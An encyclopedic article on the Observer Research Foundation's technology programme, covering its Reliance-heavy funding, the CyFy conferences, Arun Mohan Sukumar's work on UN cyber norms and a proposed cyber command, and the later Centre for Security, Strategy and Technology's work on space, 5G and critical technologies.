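# The Observer Research Foundation's technology programme: from the Cyber Initiative to the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology

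## ORF, its funding and the start of its cyber work in 2013

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is an Indian think tank based in New Delhi, with centres in Mumbai, Kolkata and Chennai. It publishes research and commentary on foreign policy, security, economics, energy and technology. It also runs large international conferences. The best known is the Raisina Dialogue, an annual meeting on geopolitics that ORF and India's Ministry of External Affairs started in 2016. ORF's technology programme developed around a conference on cyber security in October 2013. That work is now part of the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology (CSST), which studies how states compete and cooperate over new technologies.

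ORF opened in September 1990 and has a staff of about 120. Khan and Köllner (2018), in *Foreign Policy Think Tanks in India*, called it the largest of the foreign policy think tanks that had become prominent in India since about 2009. Its main donor from the start has been the conglomerate Reliance Industries, and its president, Samir Saran, was once a vice president for corporate affairs there. Its chairman, Sunjoy Joshi, is a former civil servant who was a joint secretary in the petroleum ministry. In ORF's *Annual Report 2024* (2024), Joshi wrote that ORF published more than 2,000 short articles and 200 longer papers that year.

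### Who pays for ORF

ORF began as an initiative of Reliance, which Dhirubhai Ambani built and his son Mukesh now leads. The Caravan's *Readiness and Reliance* (2019) traces its background to a quarrel with the press. In 1986 the Indian Express ran a series alleging that Reliance had manipulated its own share price and evaded duties, and Dhirubhai came to want a newspaper of his own. In 1988 his son-in-law bought a struggling business weekly, which became the *Observer of Business and Politics* and began printing in December 1989. ORF followed nine months later, with the same backer and "Observer" in its name.

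Reliance's share of ORF's funding varies by year. The journalist Prashant Jha reported in the Hindustan Times in August 2015 that the company had supplied 95% of ORF's budget until 2009 and about 65% by the time he was writing. The evidence is firmer from 2016 onwards because ORF publishes its donors every quarter. For 2017, Khan and Köllner put ORF's income at 322 million rupees and Reliance's share at 57%. The latest year for which both domestic and foreign contributions are public is April 2024 to March 2025. The entries in ORF's *Domestic contributions received between January to March 2025* and *Foreign contributions received between January to March 2026* add up to about Rs 55.4 crore for that year (a crore is ten million). Reliance gave Rs 22.5 crore of this, roughly 2.7 million US dollars, or 41%.

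Reliance's share fell because everyone else's giving more than doubled, from about Rs 14 crore in 2017 to about Rs 33 crore in 2024–25. Reliance itself gave more in 2024–25 than the Rs 18.3 crore it had given in 2017, though not after inflation. The Gates Foundation has since become a very large donor, giving about Rs 19 crore in the year to March 2026, nearly two-thirds of ORF's foreign money. Reliance was the only domestic donor in 2024–25 whose gifts ORF listed as "core funding"; the others paid for particular projects. Core funding covers salaries, rent and research nobody has commissioned, so losing it hurts a think tank more than losing a project grant of the same size.

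This funding matters more for a programme that advises on telecoms, data and online platforms than it would for one on Central Asia. Telecom is one of Reliance's main businesses, alongside energy and retail (Das, 2026, *Reliance paid ₹2.16 lakh crore to the government in FY26*). Decisions about who may hold personal data, which equipment a network operator may buy and how to regulate platforms are worth a great deal to such a company and to other ORF donors. Facebook's Indian company gave ORF Rs 2.2 crore in 2017, about 7% of that year's income, and Google, Microsoft, Twitter, Netflix and Uber gave smaller sums. Huawei's Indian company gave Rs 10 lakh (a million rupees) at the end of 2016. During the border stand-off with China in 2020, *ORF too got China fund* (Singh, 2020) drew attention to a further Rs 1.76 crore that the Chinese consulate in Kolkata had given in 2016 and 2017.

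These donors have different interests. A law that makes companies keep Indians' data in India costs a foreign platform money and may well help an Indian company that owns networks there. Readers therefore can't infer ORF's position directly from its donor list, but they have good reason to ask which donor gains when they read any ORF paper on data or telecoms.

ORF responds mostly by asserting its independence, describing what it offers as "non-partisan, independent, and well-researched insights". It can also point to the donor lists it discloses, which its critics use, whereas Khan and Köllner had no budget figure for two of its rivals, Carnegie India and Gateway House. But The Caravan's *Parent Entity* (2020) described ORF as "deeply tied to Reliance both financially and operationally". One such tie is that Jagannatha Kumar, the chief executive of the Reliance Foundation, is honorary treasurer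 on ORF's board of trustees. Much of this criticism comes from a single reporter, Urvashi Sarkar, who also argued in The Wire that think tanks' claims to be free of their funders' influence "merit investigation".

A second worry concerns ORF's ties to the government. Khan and Köllner estimate that the foreign ministry supplied around 4% of ORF's money in 2017, and the foreign minister's son joined ORF in 2019 to direct its new initiative in the United States. The German broadcaster DW counted ORF among the prominent think tanks that had escaped the official pressure put on others, and described it as close to India's foreign policy apparatus. These ties call for scrutiny, but they do not on their own prove that anyone dictated a conclusion.

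### The ideas the programme started from

Cyber norms, a recurring term in ORF's early work on the internet, are agreed expectations of how states should behave in cyberspace. Most are not legally binding. A panel at ORF's 2015 conference discussed a proposed norm that would keep governments from tampering with the internet's backbone, the shared infrastructure and standards on which everyone's traffic depends. Norms are in demand because states break into each other's networks in ways that do serious damage but stop short of war. In its prospectus for the 2014 conference, ORF (2014) complained that no universally agreed rules covered such intrusions.

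Governments find it hard to agree partly because they define the subject differently. According to the same ORF prospectus, liberal democracies think of cyber security as protecting networks from sabotage and intrusion, while authoritarian governments prefer to speak of information security, which includes content and perhaps online dissent. A promise not to attack another state's "information security" could then oblige a democracy to help silence that state's critics.

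Multistakeholder governance means that companies, engineers and civil society groups make the internet's rules alongside governments. The standard example is ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names. The usual alternative is control by a United Nations body, such as the International Telecommunication Union, where governments decide. Many developing countries had a practical grievance because the root servers that anchor the domain name system were, by ORF's account, all in the United States, Japan, Britain and Sweden. Index on Censorship, a group that campaigns for free expression, noted in 2013 that India had shown interest in a UN-led structure over the previous few years and then backed away.

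Diplomats call formal negotiation between governments Track 1 and talks among private experts Track 2. A Track 1.5 dialogue brings together serving officials and outside experts, and lets an official try out an idea without committing the government to it. Khan and Köllner found ORF heavily involved in both Track 1.5 and Track 2 diplomacy.

### The first CyFy

CyFy, ORF's conference on cyber security and internet governance, first met on 14 and 15 October 2013 at the Oberoi Hotel in New Delhi. Mahima Kaul, then a fellow at ORF, was one of its coordinators and by the next year headed ORF's Cyber and Media Initiative. ORF organised the conference with the Indian industry association FICCI. The American defence company Raytheon and the Bombay Stock Exchange sponsored it, and the government's National Security Council Secretariat supported it. By ORF's count, 250 people attended on the first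 day and 150 on the second.

According to the abstract that the Internet Democracy Project (2013), an Indian advocacy group, posted for the meeting, cyberspace was becoming contested territory and would "inevitably be securitised", or treated as a matter of national security. The speakers listed in ORF's agenda, *The India Conference on Cyber Security & Cyber Governance*, fitted that view. They included the National Security Adviser and his deputy, a senior NATO official who worked on emerging security challenges, a Reliance executive and the Estonian minister Jaak Aaviksoo, whose country had suffered a crippling cyber attack. American officials were also on the agenda but did not attend because of a US government shutdown. Edward Snowden had exposed the scale of American surveillance a few months earlier.

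In the opening session, Kapil Sibal, the communications minister, argued that Indian law should apply to any violation in cyberspace that affects India, much as it applies inside an Indian embassy in New York. The sharpest exchange came on the second day, in the panel on privacy and national security. According to Index on Censorship, journalists and civil society members pressed a government official to explain the Central Monitoring System, India's opaque surveillance programme, and then to give the official definition of privacy, but he did neither.

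Panels might praise open, multistakeholder discussion, but candid talk about security was still going on elsewhere. According to the same report, some officials asked in private why there were no closed-door sessions for governments, or at least a rule against quoting speakers by name.

ORF said that in 2014 the government invited it to join a Working Group on Internet Governance under the communications ministry for three years, and it presented the invitation as official recognition of the success of its CyFy conference. ORF said this while advertising the next conference, and the order of events alone does not establish that CyFy earned it the seat. Still, the minister in charge of that ministry had spoken at the conference's opening, and a place in a government working group was a quick entry into policy for a programme barely a year old.

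### From internet governance to technology and society

The conference had grown by 2014, when it drew 350 attendees and more than 55 speakers from 12 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Cyfy 2015* (2015). One session that year was titled "ICANN or ICAN'T?". The October 2015 conference ran for three days, according to the programme in ORF's *CyFy*, with panels on cyber arms control, national emergency response teams and harassment of women online. Speakers came from Uganda, Kenya, Nepal and Pakistan, and from the American, German and French governments. Arun Mohan Sukumar, who by then led the programme and would later co-chair CyFy, moderated a discussion of the American government's plan to give up its oversight of key internet functions. Reliance staff took part again. Raghu Raman, an executive at the company, chaired the panel on protecting critical infrastructure, and a colleague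 spoke on the panel about the internet's backbone.

The fourth CyFy, in September 2016, had the theme "Digital Asia". According to Digital Watch's *CyFy* (2016), its organisers asked whether regional rules were splitting a technically unified internet into political blocs. ORF also ran a sister conference, CyFy Africa, in Tangier, Morocco.

Several companies and foundations with an interest in the subject gave money to ORF in these years. ORF's *Foreign contributions received between April to June 2022* lists payments from ICANN of between Rs 6 lakh and Rs 17 lakh every year from 2016 to 2019, always between August and November. The Hewlett Foundation, one of whose staff had chaired a CyFy panel in 2015, gave Rs 4.3 crore between 2016 and 2020. The dates suggest a connection with CyFy, but it is likely at best, because ORF does not give the purpose of foreign gifts.

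Between 2016 and 2018, CyFy's subtitle changed from "cyber security and internet governance" to "technology, security and society". The broader subtitle suited an agenda in which personal data and social media had become central. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology that favours a limited role for governments in the internet, wrote the most detailed outside account of a CyFy, covering the October 2018 meeting. It called the meeting the fifth CyFy, but it was the sixth counting from 2013.

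It mainly criticised the choice of speakers, which it said suggested that India was readier to listen to the West than to promote its own agenda. It thought India's position was still evident, but found it muddled.

The clearest case was a draft Personal Data Protection Bill, modelled largely on European law, which would have required companies to store Indians' personal data inside the country. Joshi told the audience that anyone who treats data as a national resource to be kept inside the country does not "completely realize the nature of the Internet". Panellists added that storing data locally does not by itself make it private. The minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, instead stressed the state's role and said that privacy must not shield terrorism and corruption. The Internet Governance Project also pointed to an imbalance in the underlying legal idea that data is held in trust. A private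 company would be answerable to the people whose data it held and bound by their consent, while the government would have absolute rights, as with the Aadhaar identity system.

Gulshan Rai, the national cybersecurity coordinator, said that India wanted one framework of cyber norms that every country accepted, rather than separate deals among like-minded states. Officials also promised to follow the multistakeholder approach, but the Internet Governance Project noted that "no one specified the exact ways of doing so". Microsoft presented a petition for "digital peace" at the meeting and gave ORF Rs 25.6 lakh later that month. The timing does not show that Microsoft paid for the session, but ORF could clear up the matter by publishing what each foreign gift was for.

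The Internet Governance Project's criticism of the guest list applies more to the 2018 conference than to the CyFy series as a whole. The 2015 programme included speakers from Beijing and Moscow and a good number from Africa and South Asia. The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer, because officials had endorsed the multistakeholder idea at CyFy since 2013 but still had not said how it would work.

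ORF held CyFy again in 2021, under the newer subtitle. ORF's recording *ORF CyFy 2021* (2021) features the government minister Anurag Thakur. ORF's annual report for 2024 lists six forums, including the Raisina Dialogue and newer meetings in Kigali and Cape Town, but not CyFy.

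## The Cyber Initiative under Arun Mohan Sukumar, 2015 to 2019

Arun Mohan Sukumar, a lawyer who had served on the editorial board of the newspaper The Hindu, headed ORF's technology programme from 2015 to 2019. He had studied law in Hyderabad and international affairs at the Fletcher School in the United States, then worked on internet governance at National Law University Delhi. At ORF he wrote mostly about how states should treat each other in cyberspace and what India should do while the larger powers argued over the question.

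The programme changed its name several times under Sukumar. In his 2016 articles he called himself head of the "Cyber Initiative". ORF's staff biography of April 2017 used a longer name, which appears in the title of a blog's repost, *Arun Sukumar heads ORF's Cyber Security and Internet Governance Initiative* (2017). The two names probably overlapped, since the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung used both in a single event notice, *Discussion of Indian Cyber Security Policy with Arun Mohan Sukumar*. By October 2019 ORF was calling him head of the "Technology and Media Initiative". Founding Fuel's later biography, *Arun Mohan Sukumar*, shortens this to "Technology Initiative" for the whole period.

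### The argument over cyber norms

Governments negotiated cyber norms mainly in the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts (UN GGE), a small group of experts from different states that tries to agree on a joint report. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a report, and its reports are not binding. Although the experts do not formally represent their governments, Sukumar (2016) pointed out in *UN Reconstitutes its Top Cyber Body, This Time With India* that in practice they keep closely to the official line.

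In 2013 the group agreed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace. In 2015 it added norms for peacetime. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, summarised four that the United States had promoted: states should not interfere with each other's critical infrastructure, should not target each other's computer emergency response teams, should help other countries investigate attacks, and are responsible for what originates from their territory.

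India had belonged to the 2013 group but not to the next one. Officials attributed this to regional rotation, which gave the seat to Pakistan. Sukumar reported that diplomats in the group also blamed India's refusal to sign the outcome of NetMundial, a 2014 conference on internet governance in Brazil. India returned in 2016, when the group grew from 20 members to 25. Sukumar advised the Indian government to back norms that would make cyberspace more stable, but to resist controls on technology transfer and keep its freedom to build cyber capabilities. He thought the group's report would probably become the basis of a cyber treaty if its members could break their deadlocks.

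The talks collapsed on 23 June 2017 over paragraph 34 of the draft, which dealt with how international law applies. According to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), the dispute concerned three additions to the principles agreed in 2015: self-defence; international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight; and the right to take countermeasures. Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts, such as hacking back, that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. Cuba objected publicly that the text would legitimise war in cyberspace, and Russia and China reportedly opposed it too.

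Just Security's contributors thought the legal questions were easy and blamed the objecting states for politicising settled law. They argued that humanitarian law applies to new weapons as it does to old ones, and that applying it to a war does not make the war legitimate. In *The UN GGE Failed. Is International Law in Cyberspace Doomed As Well?*, Sukumar (2017) blamed both camps. He called the objection about militarisation "untenable", but thought that insisting on countermeasures below the threshold of force could encourage destabilising conduct.

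His main complaint was that the negotiators had thrown away the progress they had made. Two of them had confirmed to him that, before the deadlock, the group had agreed on what it means for a state to "knowingly" let others use its territory for attacks. It had also agreed on steps to curb the spread of malicious tools and to stop companies from attacking third parties, and had come close to declaring attacks on critical parts of the domain name system unacceptable. Sukumar argued that specific commitments like these would do more for order in cyberspace than endorsing legal principles whose consequences nobody had worked out.

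Michele Markoff, the American negotiator, reasonably answered that a report which left out the lawful responses to an attack would neither deter attackers nor reassure other states that those responses have legal limits. A norm against harbouring hackers is weaker if the victim has no agreed remedy. On tactics, though, the record favours Sukumar. Ann Väljataga noted in *Back to Square One*, published by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE), that the meetings had produced results only as long as they worked around self-defence and countermeasures.

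Sukumar attributed the governments' positions to their military interests. States with weaker conventional forces feared that a right of self-defence would let stronger ones answer a cyber operation with conventional weapons. India might welcome such a right because it would want that option against Pakistan. Countries building up offensive cyber tools were reluctant to accept humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, before they had tested what the tools did. By his account, these interests had not stopped negotiators from already accepting several detailed norms.

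Even the agreed norms were hard to apply. An unsigned essay on ORF's website, *The responsibility to inspect*, examined when a state can be said to know about an attack from its territory. The government may actually know, or a court may decide that it should have known. Under the second test, a government that monitors its networks more closely increases its liability, and poorer countries can't monitor theirs as well as rich ones. The essay proposed tying each state's duty to its capacity. That would be fairer to developing countries, but it would also let a government that tolerates hackers claim that it lacked the capacity to comply.

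Sukumar predicted that the failure would push states towards national doctrines and bilateral or regional deals. Several states later published detailed legal positions, but India did not, according to Basu's *Ideological Agnosticism and Selective Engagement* (2024). The UN process recovered. The next UN GGE reached consensus in 2021, according to Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace*, and the UN has since created a permanent body on the subject, which was due to begin work in March 2026.

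### Sukumar's official roles

Sukumar also had three roles close to the negotiations. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, invited him to serve as an independent legal expert to the UN GGE. Governments nominate the group's members, so this role made him an outside adviser rather than India's negotiator.

He was also the non-governmental member of India's official delegation to the consultations on the Tallinn Manual. The manual is a non-binding study of how existing international law applies to cyber operations, written by legal experts convened under NATO's cyber defence centre. The Dutch government helped states to comment on the second edition. In India, Sukumar was a member of a group on cyber norms that the National Security Advisor set up in 2017 and that included people from outside government.

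These descriptions come from biographical notes, which are good evidence that officials wanted a lawyer from ORF to take part but don't show what he changed by doing so.

### The proposal for a cyber command

In March 2016 Sukumar and Colonel R. K. Sharma, who had held a chair for the defence forces at ORF, proposed a new national agency. *The Cyber Command* (Sukumar and Sharma, 2016) listed eight bodies that helped manage India's cyber security, with four ministries on top of them, and criticised their overlapping mandates and duplicated work. India was also unusually hard to defend because much of its citizens' data was held abroad, where Indian authorities had little power to investigate a breach, and because Indians used too wide a range of devices for any single security standard to fit them all. An article in The Hindu made the same point about devices, noting that Apple had 44% of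 the American phone market and less than 1% of India's.

The proposed National Cyber Security Agency would report to the Prime Minister's Office. Its head would preferably be the Chief of Defence Staff, a post that India had not yet created. A policy wing would bring together the ministries, with places for academics and think tanks. An operations wing would have two halves. One would defend military and civilian infrastructure and absorb CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team. The other would break into foreign networks, scout them in peacetime and keep a database of targets. A research centre would analyse the intelligence. Part of the agency was to be working by 2020 and all of it by 2025.

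They reasoned that no country can stop every attack, so India should collect enough intelligence to predict the serious ones and hold enough offensive capability to deter other states from large-scale attacks. This is slightly at odds with Sukumar's work on norms, whose purpose the paper described as restraint. Indian officials were aware of the tension. Arvind Gupta, then deputy national security adviser, said in 2016 that states might well be secretly developing cyber weapons while they discussed norms.

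The plan was weakest on oversight. One team would monitor social media inside India and pass data to other organisations as it saw fit. Sukumar and Sharma conceded that the plan might create an all-pervasive "super" agency, but they proposed no court or parliamentary committee to check it. This omission is serious because Indian officials had declined, at the first CyFy, to explain an existing surveillance programme.

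India created a Defence Cyber Agency in 2018. Devanny and Laudrain (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment study *Interpreting India's Cyber Statecraft*, compared it to a cyber command, but it serves only the armed forces. CERT-In stayed with the information technology ministry, and a civilian intelligence agency under the prime minister kept its own cyber operations. The new agency had an estimated 1,000 staff in 2018, and Devanny and Laudrain found that it was growing more slowly, and with fewer resources, than the armed forces had wanted. *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, also described India's command structure as decentralised. The government had acted on the military part of the problem but had not adopted the ORF paper's main idea, which was to merge civilian and military bodies.

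The paper's call for a national cyber strategy was less successful. Riva Ganguly Das, a senior Indian diplomat, said in October 2020 that the government would probably launch one by the end of that month, according to ORF's *Report of the Second India-ASEAN Track 1.5 Dialogue on cyber issues* (2021). More than two years later, UNIDIR's *India International Cyber Operations* (2022) still listed the strategy among the policies due for release. A framework assigning responsibility for protecting critical infrastructure followed in 2023, but Devanny and Laudrain still saw no cohesive strategy in 2025.

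### Police access to data held in the United States

The programme's work on police data addressed a common problem, which is that Indian police often need evidence held by American companies. ORF's *Sharing data across borders* (2018) explained that even when a crime takes place in India and both the suspect and the victim are Indian, police must ask the United States government for the messages if the suspect planned the crime on an American messaging service. These requests go through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which each government collects evidence for the other, and the process is slow. In *Hitting Refresh*, Mohanty and Srikumar (2017) examined the causes of the inefficiency and suggested short-term and long-term reforms.

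In March 2018 the United States passed the CLOUD Act, which allows it to sign executive agreements with chosen countries. Police in those countries can then obtain data without going through the American government each time. In January 2019 Srikumar and colleagues interviewed Indian police, technology companies, civil society groups and current and former officials for *India-US data sharing for law enforcement*, which considered whether India could get such an agreement. In 2020 ORF published *India's Access to Criminal Evidence in the U.S.*, in which Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and Jayakumar proposed a framework for an agreement.

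The difficulty lay largely in Indian law. In *Cross-Border Data Access for Law Enforcement*, also written for Carnegie, Parsheera and Jha (2020) thought India was well placed to lead on international data agreements if it first reformed its surveillance rules. Two years after ORF's framework, the Atlantic Council's *Trading in US-India data flows* still recommended that the two governments open talks on police access to data. ORF had identified a real problem early and kept working on it, but by 2022 its work had not led to an agreement.

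Supporters of data localisation, the local-storage rule debated at CyFy in 2018, often argue that it would give police easier access to data. An executive agreement would weaken that argument, which would suit the American platforms that were among ORF's donors. It would also help Indian police officers who wait months for evidence, so the overlap with donors' interests is no reason to dismiss the proposal.

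### Dialogues with the United States and ASEAN

In September 2015 the Indian and American governments agreed to start a Track 1.5 dialogue on cyber issues. ORF and the Council on Foreign Relations hosted its first meeting in Washington on 10 and 11 May 2016. India's national cybersecurity coordinator, Gulshan Rai, chaired it. The agenda was weighted towards business topics, with sessions on start-ups, connected devices and data protection for companies. The hosts promised to publish a two-year road map with policy recommendations.

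ORF's *First US-India Track 1.5 Cyber Dialogue held in Washington DC* overstated the meeting's importance by presenting it as "a pivotal moment" in discussions of India's digital economy. The two governments had run a joint cyber security forum since 2002, and they held their fifth official Cyber Dialogue in New Delhi that September, according to the White House's *Joint Statement* (2016). By then they were carrying out a bilateral framework on cyber cooperation. Sukumar had written in June that they expected to sign it by August, so the negotiations were probably well advanced when ORF's guests met in May.

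ORF America, the foundation's American affiliate, has since started another Track 1.5 dialogue, on AI and other technologies, with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. According to ORF America, more than 60 people attended the launch. The speakers included the chief executive of Jio Platforms, Reliance's digital company.

The dialogue with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is better documented. ORF and India's foreign ministry held the first round in New Delhi on 14 October 2019, near the end of Sukumar's time there. Nearly 40 people, including officials from Cambodia, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, discussed data governance, cyber security and cyber norms. Vijay Thakur Singh, the senior Indian diplomat present, thanked ORF for "helping us implement a longstanding commitment". Rai, who had chaired ORF's 2016 dialogue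 as an official, had since joined ORF and attended as a distinguished fellow.

Much of the first round concerned who gains from data. In ORF's *India-ASEAN Track 1.5 Dialogue on Cyber Issues* (2019), the organisers noted that American and Chinese firms held 90% of the market value of the 70 largest digital platforms. They urged India and ASEAN to coordinate their rules on investment, competition and tax. They also complained that Western governments had driven the work on cyber norms and focused it too heavily on security. Participants were less sure about data localisation, for much the same reason as CyFy's panellists the year before.

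Thirty-seven experts met online for the second round on 12 October 2020. They disagreed over anonymity. One official said criminals had turned it into a weapon, while others defended it as one of the few protections that persecuted minorities have. Their main proposals were a regional convention on cybercrime and a shared portal to guide police through requests for legal assistance. The third round followed on 20 October 2021.

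ASEAN and India held their first official cyber policy dialogue in Singapore on 16 October 2024. According to Business Standard's *First Asean-India cybersecurity policy dialogue held in Singapore* (2024), it covered cyber threats, national policies, developments at the UN and training. Track 1.5 dialogues are meant to lead to official talks like these, which are the best evidence that the programme's diplomacy had a practical result. However, the foreign ministry had co-hosted the earlier rounds and may have intended to hold an official dialogue all along. The agenda was also much more modest than a regional convention.

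### How much influence the programme had

According to independent researchers, people outside government play a small part in India's cyber diplomacy. Devanny and Laudrain found that the foreign ministry leads the negotiations, while security agencies around the prime minister hold more power over the most sensitive matters. Official delegations rarely include anyone from outside government, and civil society does not contribute prominently. Basu similarly wrote that advocacy groups had focused on urgent domestic laws and companies on rules that affected their business, so nobody pressed the government hard on UN norms.

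Devanny and Laudrain draw on Basu's work for much of this point, so the two findings are not fully independent. Basu's judgement carries some weight because he belonged to the circle of experts he was describing, and his links to ORF included taking part in the 2019 ASEAN dialogue. Sukumar's place on the Tallinn delegation is an exception to the general pattern, but one seat is not enough to overturn it.

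A better test is to compare his advice with what India did. He wanted India to keep its freedom to build cyber capabilities, and it has, but a government that prizes strategic autonomy would very likely have done so without him. His more distinctive advice was to put more effort into detailed norms than into statements of legal principle, and India has not followed it. Basu found that India gives a low priority to norms negotiated at the UN and prefers practical measures such as joint exercises and a portal for sharing information. The programme gave the government expertise and a place to meet foreign counterparts, but there is little sign that it changed the government's views.

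Sukumar published *Midnight's Machines*, a political history of technology in India, in November 2019, and later took a doctorate at the Fletcher School. He then taught at Leiden University in the Netherlands and is now an assistant professor at Ashoka University in India, according to Ashoka University's *Arun Sukumar*. He still works on the same questions. *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime* (Sukumar, Broeders and Kello, 2024) examined why states avoid formal cooperation on cyber security even as attacks grow more sophisticated.

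## The new centre under Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan

ORF set up the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology (CSST) in 2021, with Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan as its first director. Her background was in nuclear and space policy rather than internet governance. She entered the field around the time of India's 1998 nuclear tests and worked from 2003 to 2007 at the National Security Council Secretariat, the government office that later supported the first CyFy. In 2018 and 2019 she advised a UN expert group on preventing an arms race in outer space. According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's profile, *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan*, she also co-chaired a group on strategic technologies for the Indian government's 2020 science policy.

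As director, she said in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *Raji Rajagopalan* that Indian security officials had too little contact with outside experts, and that attempts to correct this had not achieved much. She had worked both inside and outside government, and her complaint fits what independent researchers found about India's cyber diplomacy. She also named China as the most important factor in India's relations with the United States and the world, and much of the centre's work on technology started from that view.

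### A merger in 2021

ORF does not seem to have announced the centre's founding, but author notes narrow the date to between April and December 2021. In October 2020, Rajagopalan headed ORF's Nuclear and Space Policy Initiative, while Trisha Ray, who would write most of ORF's early AI papers, was a junior fellow in the separate Cyber Initiative. When the Carnegie Endowment published Ray's *The Encryption Debate in India* on 31 March 2021, her author note listed her in ORF's Technology and Media Program. By 9 December, when ORF published her *Common but Different Futures*, she belonged to the CSST.

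The centre may have existed by the summer of 2021. AsiaGlobal Online's *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan* lists Rajagopalan as its director, and her latest article there is from July 2021, but the site could have updated her biography later. The March author note may also have been out of date, so it doesn't completely rule out an earlier start.

It is fairly safe to infer that ORF merged the two programmes, because Rajagopalan and Ray worked in separate programmes in 2020 and in the same centre a year later. The centre's publication list, ORF's *Issue Briefs*, also combines the nuclear, space and cyber papers, including several that ORF published before the centre existed.

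### From data rules to reactors and satellites

The centre continued to work on older internet questions. In her encryption paper, Ray examined new Indian rules that made large messaging services identify the first sender of a message when a court or an authorised official ordered it. Services such as WhatsApp encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. Officials argued that the companies could tag each message and trace it without decrypting it, but Ray thought it was unclear whether this would work. She also noted that the latest version of the data protection bill debated at CyFy in 2018 let the government exempt any of its agencies.

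The centre also published on subjects that the Cyber Initiative had barely touched. Rajagopalan wrote about space, nuclear security, the Quad (a grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States) and the supply chains for critical technologies. Pulkit Mohan wrote on nuclear security, including the protection of India's nuclear systems from cyber attack, a topic that both older programmes shared. Shravishtha Ajaykumar covered laboratory safety, biological and chemical weapons and data protection, and Prateek Tripathi covered quantum computing. Sameer Patil, who would succeed Rajagopalan, wrote on cyber security, defence and China's digital investments abroad. Ray covered the geopolitics of emerging technologies, AI governance and 5G, according to Forum 2000's *Trisha Ray*.

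Some people on the publication list were not employees. Three of the five people who wrote the report on India and Australia worked for ASPI, and some staff kept publishing with ORF after they left.

ORF's concern about 5G was China. Digital Watch describes a 2020 commentary that weighed the technology's economic benefits for India against the risks of relying on the Chinese supplier Huawei. Huawei made a small donation to ORF in 2016, but this does not seem to have softened ORF's treatment of the company.

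Rajagopalan's main argument about space was that the rules are decades old. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans weapons of mass destruction in space but not conventional ones, and it predates cyber attacks on satellites. She wanted India and the United States to work together on new rules, but the large powers disagree even about the old ones. In April 2024 she wrote about a UN resolution, proposed by Japan and the United States and vetoed by Russia, that would have reaffirmed the existing norm against weapons of mass destruction in space.

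She was more relaxed about nuclear war in South Asia, and argued in her interview that Americans worry too much about escalation between India and Pakistan. She said none of their crises in over two decades had carried a serious nuclear risk. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because two decades without a nuclear exchange would also be likely if the risk each year were small but real.

### The India–Australia report on critical technologies

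Geotech, short for the geopolitics of technology, is about how states compete and cooperate over chips, networks, data and AI. The fullest early statement of ORF's version was *Critical technologies and the Indo-Pacific*, by Bachhawat, Cave and colleagues (2020), including Rajagopalan and Ray. It appeared in October 2020, shortly before the merger, and set out two aims for countries such as India and Australia. They should develop important technologies together so that authoritarian states could not dominate them and gain power over others, and they should agree on rules for using those technologies that would protect every state's rights and chances of development.

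The report drew mostly on government documents, news reports and studies by other institutes, and presented this evidence as case studies of 5G, AI, quantum technology, space and critical minerals. The two institutes also ran an online survey of people in government, business and universities. They said the replies had shaped parts of the report, but they printed no results.

The minerals case was the strongest because the dependence on China could be measured. China produced 80% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for batteries, phones and weapons. Australia came second with 11%. India had large deposits but still imported the processed material, partly because state-owned companies had left most of the deposits untouched. Bachhawat and colleagues recommended freer trade in these minerals between India and Australia and an Indian government office devoted to them.

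The 5G case was less careful. It stated that India had barred state-owned telecom companies from using Chinese suppliers, but one of the two news articles cited for this called the ban "a hoax" in its headline. It also warned that excluding Huawei would leave operators dependent on Nokia and Ericsson, and mentioned that Reliance Jio was about to test its own 5G technology. Reliance, ORF's main donor, stood to gain from a market without Chinese equipment. The report disclosed a grant of A$40,000 from the Australian High Commission but did not mention Reliance's interest. Its advice on 5G was mild, however. It recommended that the two countries help others in the region learn about network security and standards.

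The most expensive of the 14 recommendations was an Indo-Pacific Technology Fund, to help smaller countries develop technology and train people. India and Australia would each put in US$75 million, and companies would add US$100 million. Bachhawat and colleagues also proposed two Track 1.5 dialogues, one on critical technologies and one on space. They wanted the two countries to build a shared set of Earth-observation satellites and to co-lead a regional chapter of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that promotes responsible AI.

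They were franker about India than one might expect from a think tank so close to the Indian government, writing that "rising illiberalism in India", including internet shutdowns and the treatment of minorities, made Canberra uncomfortable.

The Diplomat's *New Think Tank Report Presents Ambitious Agenda for Australia-India Tech Cooperation* (2020) covered the report favourably, but Rajagopalan wrote a weekly column for that magazine. Policy moved in the direction the report recommended, and Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, has since described a partnership with India that covers AI, space technology and telecoms. The report did not necessarily cause this, since the two prime ministers had signed an agreement on cyber and critical technologies, with A$12.7 million for research, in June 2020, four months before the report came out.

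### The Quad and hackers for hire

The Quad agreed on a cybersecurity partnership in May 2022, and the following year it set out principles for the software its governments buy. ORF writers treated the group as the natural place for democracies to act together against Chinese and Russian hacking. In *Cyber Mercenaries*, Ray and Vats (2023) applied the idea to private groups that hack networks for paying clients, including governments. Both had left ORF by then. Ray was at the Atlantic Council in Washington, and Antara Vats was on a fellowship that placed her in India's information technology ministry.

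Using categories from the scholar Tim Maurer, they described three ways a state can work through such groups. It can delegate an operation to them, support volunteers who share its aims, or knowingly tolerate attacks it could stop. Hiring outsiders saves money and makes it harder to prove who was responsible. India was a source of the problem as well as a victim. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had linked an Indian company, BellTroX, to attacks on American non-profit groups, including some campaigning against the oil company Exxon.

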